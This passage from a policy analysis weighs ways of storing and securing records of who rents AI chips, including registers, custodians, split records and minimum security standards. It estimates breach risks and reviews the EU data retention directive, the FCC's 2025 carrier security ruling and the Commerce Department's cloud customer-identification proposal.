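The low figures in the table assume that a thief can't use the request system to copy whole files. If officials' software could read all fifty companies' files directly, and a thief had a 2% chance of taking it over, the results would be the same as for the added register. The 1994 US wiretapping law has a safeguard against this. The FCC's *Protecting the Nation’s Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) explains that an interception at a carrier's switch requires both legal authorization and action by one of the carrier's own employees. If someone at each cloud provider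 had to approve every request, one customer at a time, a thief with a stolen government password could not copy fifty databases in an afternoon.

**Certified custodians** are companies that the government approves to store other companies' records. If five custodians each hold a fifth of the records, a break-in at one exposes at most a fifth. But the arrangement also gives attackers new ways in, through the companies' transfers to the custodians and the accounts officials use to read the files.

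Custodians lower the expected share of records exposed only if the companies delete their own copies, so custodians are best suited to records that companies don't need for billing, such as identity documents or the results of location checks. The custodians would also need to use different suppliers, or a breach at a shared supplier could expose everything.

**Different fields at different holders.** Suppose the companies store usage records under code numbers, and a separate organization keeps the list matching codes to customers' names. A thief would need both to learn who is using how much, and the table counts only records that can be matched to a name. Thefts of coded files from the companies would be as common as before. The list of names would have a 2% chance of being stolen, and on its own it would show who rents AI chips but not how many or where.

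Code numbers do little to hide the biggest customers. Only a handful of developers could be renting 50,000 chips in one place, so a thief might guess the name. The system that joins the two halves of each record is also a new target, because anyone who controls it gets complete records.

Part of the market already divides records in roughly this way. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group of mostly small and medium-sized internet companies, points out that when a reseller deals with a customer, the owner of the servers may have no reason to hold that customer's contact and payment details. Resellers guard this information because the server owner could use it to take their business. If a rule made both companies identify every customer, both would have the names, and the server owner would have names and usage together.

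### How much a security floor helps

A security floor is a minimum standard of protection that every holder must meet. Suppose it cuts the small companies' breach chance from 10% to 3%, while the three large companies already meet the standard and stay at 1%:

expected share exposed = 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 3% = 1.5%

chance of at least one breach = 1 − 0.99³ × 0.97⁴⁷ ≈ 77%

The floor lowers the expected share from 3.25% to 1.5%. On this measure, the private files are then safer than a register with a 2% breach chance, even if the register replaced them all. The floor also needs no second copy of the records. Its main new risk is the inspectors' reports, which a thief could use to find each company's weaknesses.

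A floor is much less useful to a government that can't tolerate any leak, because the fifty companies would still average about 1.4 breaches a year, down from 4.7.

The floor also does little about the largest losses. If harm grows with the square of the share stolen, the floor lowers expected yearly harm only from 0.30% to 0.21% of the harm from losing everything, because most of the expected harm comes from the three large companies. Also halving those companies' chance of a breach, to 0.5%, would lower expected harm to 0.11%. This is a good reason to set a stricter standard for companies that hold more records.

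Adding a register with a 2% breach chance on top of the floor would raise the expected share to about 3.5%, which is slightly worse than having neither the floor nor the register.

The benefit also depends on companies obeying the rule. If 14 of the 47 small companies ignored it and stayed at a 10% breach chance, the expected share would rise back above 2%. Nobody has measured how far a floor would reduce breaches at GPU clouds or chip resellers, so the drop from 10% to 3% is an assumption. But the small companies' average breach chance would only have to fall to 5% for the expected share to match the register's 2%.

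### The European Union's data retention rules

From 2006 to 2014, the European Union had an arrangement close to queries on demand. A 2006 directive made telephone and internet companies keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where. The companies had to keep these records for six months to two years, depending on the country, and give them to the authorities on request "without undue delay".

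The directive required companies to protect the stored records as well as they protected the same data on their networks, take "appropriate" measures against loss and unauthorized access, let only specially authorized staff see the records, and destroy them at the end of the retention period. Each country had to appoint an independent authority to supervise compliance.

In April 2014 the EU's highest court declared the directive invalid. Most of the reasoning in the European Court of Justice's *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) concerns privacy. The directive covered practically everyone in Europe, including people with no link to serious crime, and did not require a court or other independent body to approve access in advance. But the judges also found the security rules inadequate for such a large and sensitive collection:

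- Companies could consider the cost when deciding how much security to provide.
- Nothing ensured that companies would destroy the data irreversibly.
- Companies could store the data outside the EU, where independent supervision was not fully assured.

The objection about cost applies to compute records. A rule that requires "appropriate" security and lets a company weigh its own costs would still let the cloud provider in the earlier example turn down a monitoring service that mostly benefits others. A security floor has to specify measures that the company must take even when they cost it more than they save.

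The judgment rests on individuals' rights to privacy and data protection, so it would not automatically cover records about companies that rent chips, but it did affect later laws on personal data. *The Court of Justice and the ban on bulk data retention* describes how the court in effect applied the same principles to national retention laws in 2016.

### The FCC's ruling on telephone carriers

The United States briefly had something like a minimum security standard for telephone carriers. On January 15, 2025, after the Salt Typhoon breaches and five days before a change of administration, the FCC ruled that the 1994 wiretapping law already required carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access.

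In its ruling, the FCC listed basic practices that a carrier would probably need to follow to comply. These included changing default passwords, setting a minimum password strength, requiring multi-factor authentication, limiting staff access by role and fixing known flaws. The FCC wanted carriers to do this throughout the company, because an intruder can reach even a well-protected switch through an office computer, a customer website or a supplier. It also proposed that a wider group of communications companies certify every year that they had a security plan and were following it.

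Three trade associations petitioned the FCC to reconsider its ruling. In July 2025, staff from EPIC, Public Knowledge and the R Street Institute met FCC officials to defend the ruling against the petition (EPIC, 2025). On November 20, 2025, the FCC voted 2–1 to rescind the ruling and withdraw the proposed rules.

In its November order, the FCC argued that the earlier commissioners had misread the law. The relevant section covers interceptions within a carrier's "switching premises", not its whole network, and courts have taken "intercept" to mean capturing a message in transit, not copying stored data. The FCC also concluded that it had to write rules before it could enforce the law, that the duties were vague, and that a single approach for all carriers would work less well than cooperation. By then, carriers had agreed to install fixes faster, review who had access to their systems, search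 for intruders and share more information.

USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), issued with two other trade groups, called the ruling "prescriptive and counterproductive". Dissenting from the rescission, Commissioner Anna Gomez objected that the agency had not proposed a single protection standard or accountability mechanism (FCC, 2025).

The legal objections may well be right, but the case for relying on voluntary measures is weaker. The November order acknowledges that the Salt Typhoon hackers used publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, which basic minimum requirements would cover. According to The Record, Biden administration officials said minimum practices would have made the campaign "far riskier, harder and costlier". The carriers said they had made improvements where practical and in proportion to the risk. That approach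 leaves each carrier to weigh security against cost, as the EU directive did.

The ruling lasted ten months, too short to show whether it would have prevented breaches. Its end suggests that a minimum standard for compute records would need its own law, because the records are stored data and their holders include resellers and data centers that no telephone law covers.

### The customer-identification rule

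A rule intended to improve security can also create new files that need protecting. In January 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal followed executive orders on cyberattacks in January 2021 and on AI in October 2023. Providers would have collected each foreign customer's name, address, payment details and phone number, along with the IP address and time of each login.

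A provider may have to check all its customers to find out which are foreign. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued in its April 2024 comments that companies would therefore collect identity data from Americans too. Many of its members had never collected such data. Their sign-up systems took only enough information to send invoices and were not built to handle identity documents or compare them with live photographs.

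The coalition and the department disagreed widely about the burden:

| | Commerce Department's estimate | Coalition's comments |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | As few as 25 | Possibly more than 17,000 |
| Work to run the program | 330 hours a year | At least a year of dedicated engineering to set it up at a smaller company |
| Cost | $39 per check | More than $1 million to set up |

The $1 million figure comes from one unnamed member of a group that opposed the rule, so it may be too high. The 17,000 figure is the number of US companies in a broad census category that includes web hosting, and many of them rent out no AI chips.

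On top of the setup cost, small providers would have needed secure systems to store sensitive personal and commercial information for years, even after customers closed their accounts. A company that used to hold an email address and a card number would then also hold identity documents and the names of its business customers' owners. Even if a minimum security standard kept each company's yearly breach chance at 3%, 25 such companies would have a 53% chance of at least one breach in a year. At that rate, 17,000 companies would average 510 breaches a year.

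The coalition also expected providers to hire identity-verification firms. That could improve the checks, but if many small clouds used the same firm, a breach there could expose all their customers' documents. A safer rule might let the firm delete the documents after confirming a customer's identity and have the provider keep only the result and the date, though investigators would lose some evidence if the identity later proved false.

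The checks' effect is also uncertain. The coalition cites a 2023 report by a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, which concluded that such checks were unlikely to reduce foreign hackers' abuse of US infrastructure. Hackers could use stolen identities or move to providers abroad. But that report dealt with cyberattacks in general. A customer who needs thousands of AI chips for months has fewer alternative providers and is harder to disguise.

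The rule does not appear to have taken effect. AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, listed it as proposed but not enacted in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), based on a copy from March 2025. By then, President Trump had revoked the AI order on which the proposal partly relied. The proposal also relied on the national emergency over cyberattacks, which is still in force because the president extended it in March 2026, according to the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026).

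The export rule of November 2026 has since given data centers a different reason to build up files on who owns their customers. Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes includes no standard for protecting those files. The Bureau of Industry and Security is accepting public comments until January 19, 2027, so companies and security researchers can still ask for one.

### Costs, gaps and delays

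A floor takes a larger share of revenue from small companies, because much of the cost is the same for everyone. If compliance costs $150,000 a year, a reseller with $2 million in sales pays 7.5% of its revenue, while a cloud provider with $2 billion in sales pays 0.0075%. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition warned that smaller providers, without large legal and engineering teams, would also face more legal risk under vague rules. Some might close or sell to a larger rival.

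Heim and colleagues expect rules on computing providers to have only a limited effect on competition, because their proposed rules would cover only providers that can support large-scale AI work and customers whose workloads cost tens of millions of dollars or more. Exempting small companies is reasonable for reporting rules, but a minimum security standard with the same exemption would miss the holders whose security it was meant to improve.

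Concentration could reduce the expected share of records exposed but make each breach larger. Suppose all 47 small companies closed, the three large ones took over their customers in equal shares, and each large company kept its 1% chance of a breach. The expected share exposed would fall from 1.5% under the floor to 1%, but each breach would expose a third of all records. If harm grows with the square of the share stolen, expected harm would rise from 0.21% under the floor to 0.34%. A government worried about nearly complete thefts therefore has a security reason to keep small companies in business, as well as the usual economic ones.

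Exemptions create gaps in oversight too. The November 2026 rule's data center license applies only above a threshold equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, counted at one data center or across linked ones. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centers without any center crossing the threshold. Training one model across ten separate sites is difficult, but the company could use them for many smaller jobs. Egan and Heim anticipated this kind of evasion and recommended that providers cooperate with one another and the government to detect it, and that the government regularly review the threshold. That cooperation would mean sharing customer records, which would give thieves more places to find them.

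A government could reduce both problems by basing the requirements on what a company stores rather than on its size. A reseller with a few hundred sales records could follow a few cheap measures, such as using multi-factor authentication, fixing security flaws promptly and deleting files once the legal retention period ends. The government could reserve full audits for companies with sensitive customers or large collections of records. In its comments, the Internet Infrastructure Coalition similarly asked for clear criteria for judging the risk of each service, including how much computing power it provides.

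Queries on demand have a different weakness, which is that officials must wait for answers. If each of fifty providers has a 98% chance of replying within a day, the chance that all fifty do is only 36%. A license review that takes weeks can accommodate such delays, but an investigator trying to stop a shipment may not be able to wait. The law can set deadlines, although the EU's phrase "without undue delay" was too vague to guarantee an answer by a particular day.

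Searches of private files can also return wrong answers. One provider may list a customer under its parent company's name and another under a subsidiary's, so a search for either name misses some of the records. Errors can also lead to large deletions, as when the NSA deleted three years of call records over "technical irregularities." A register is faster to search, but it can contain the same errors if companies send it badly labeled files, and its copies go out of date between filings.

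Officials could speed up queries with an index showing which providers serve which customers. They would then question perhaps three companies about a suspect instead of all fifty, so fewer people would learn the suspect's name. But the index would be a central register of every customer's name and suppliers, which may be the most useful part of the records to a spy looking for one military contractor's chips.
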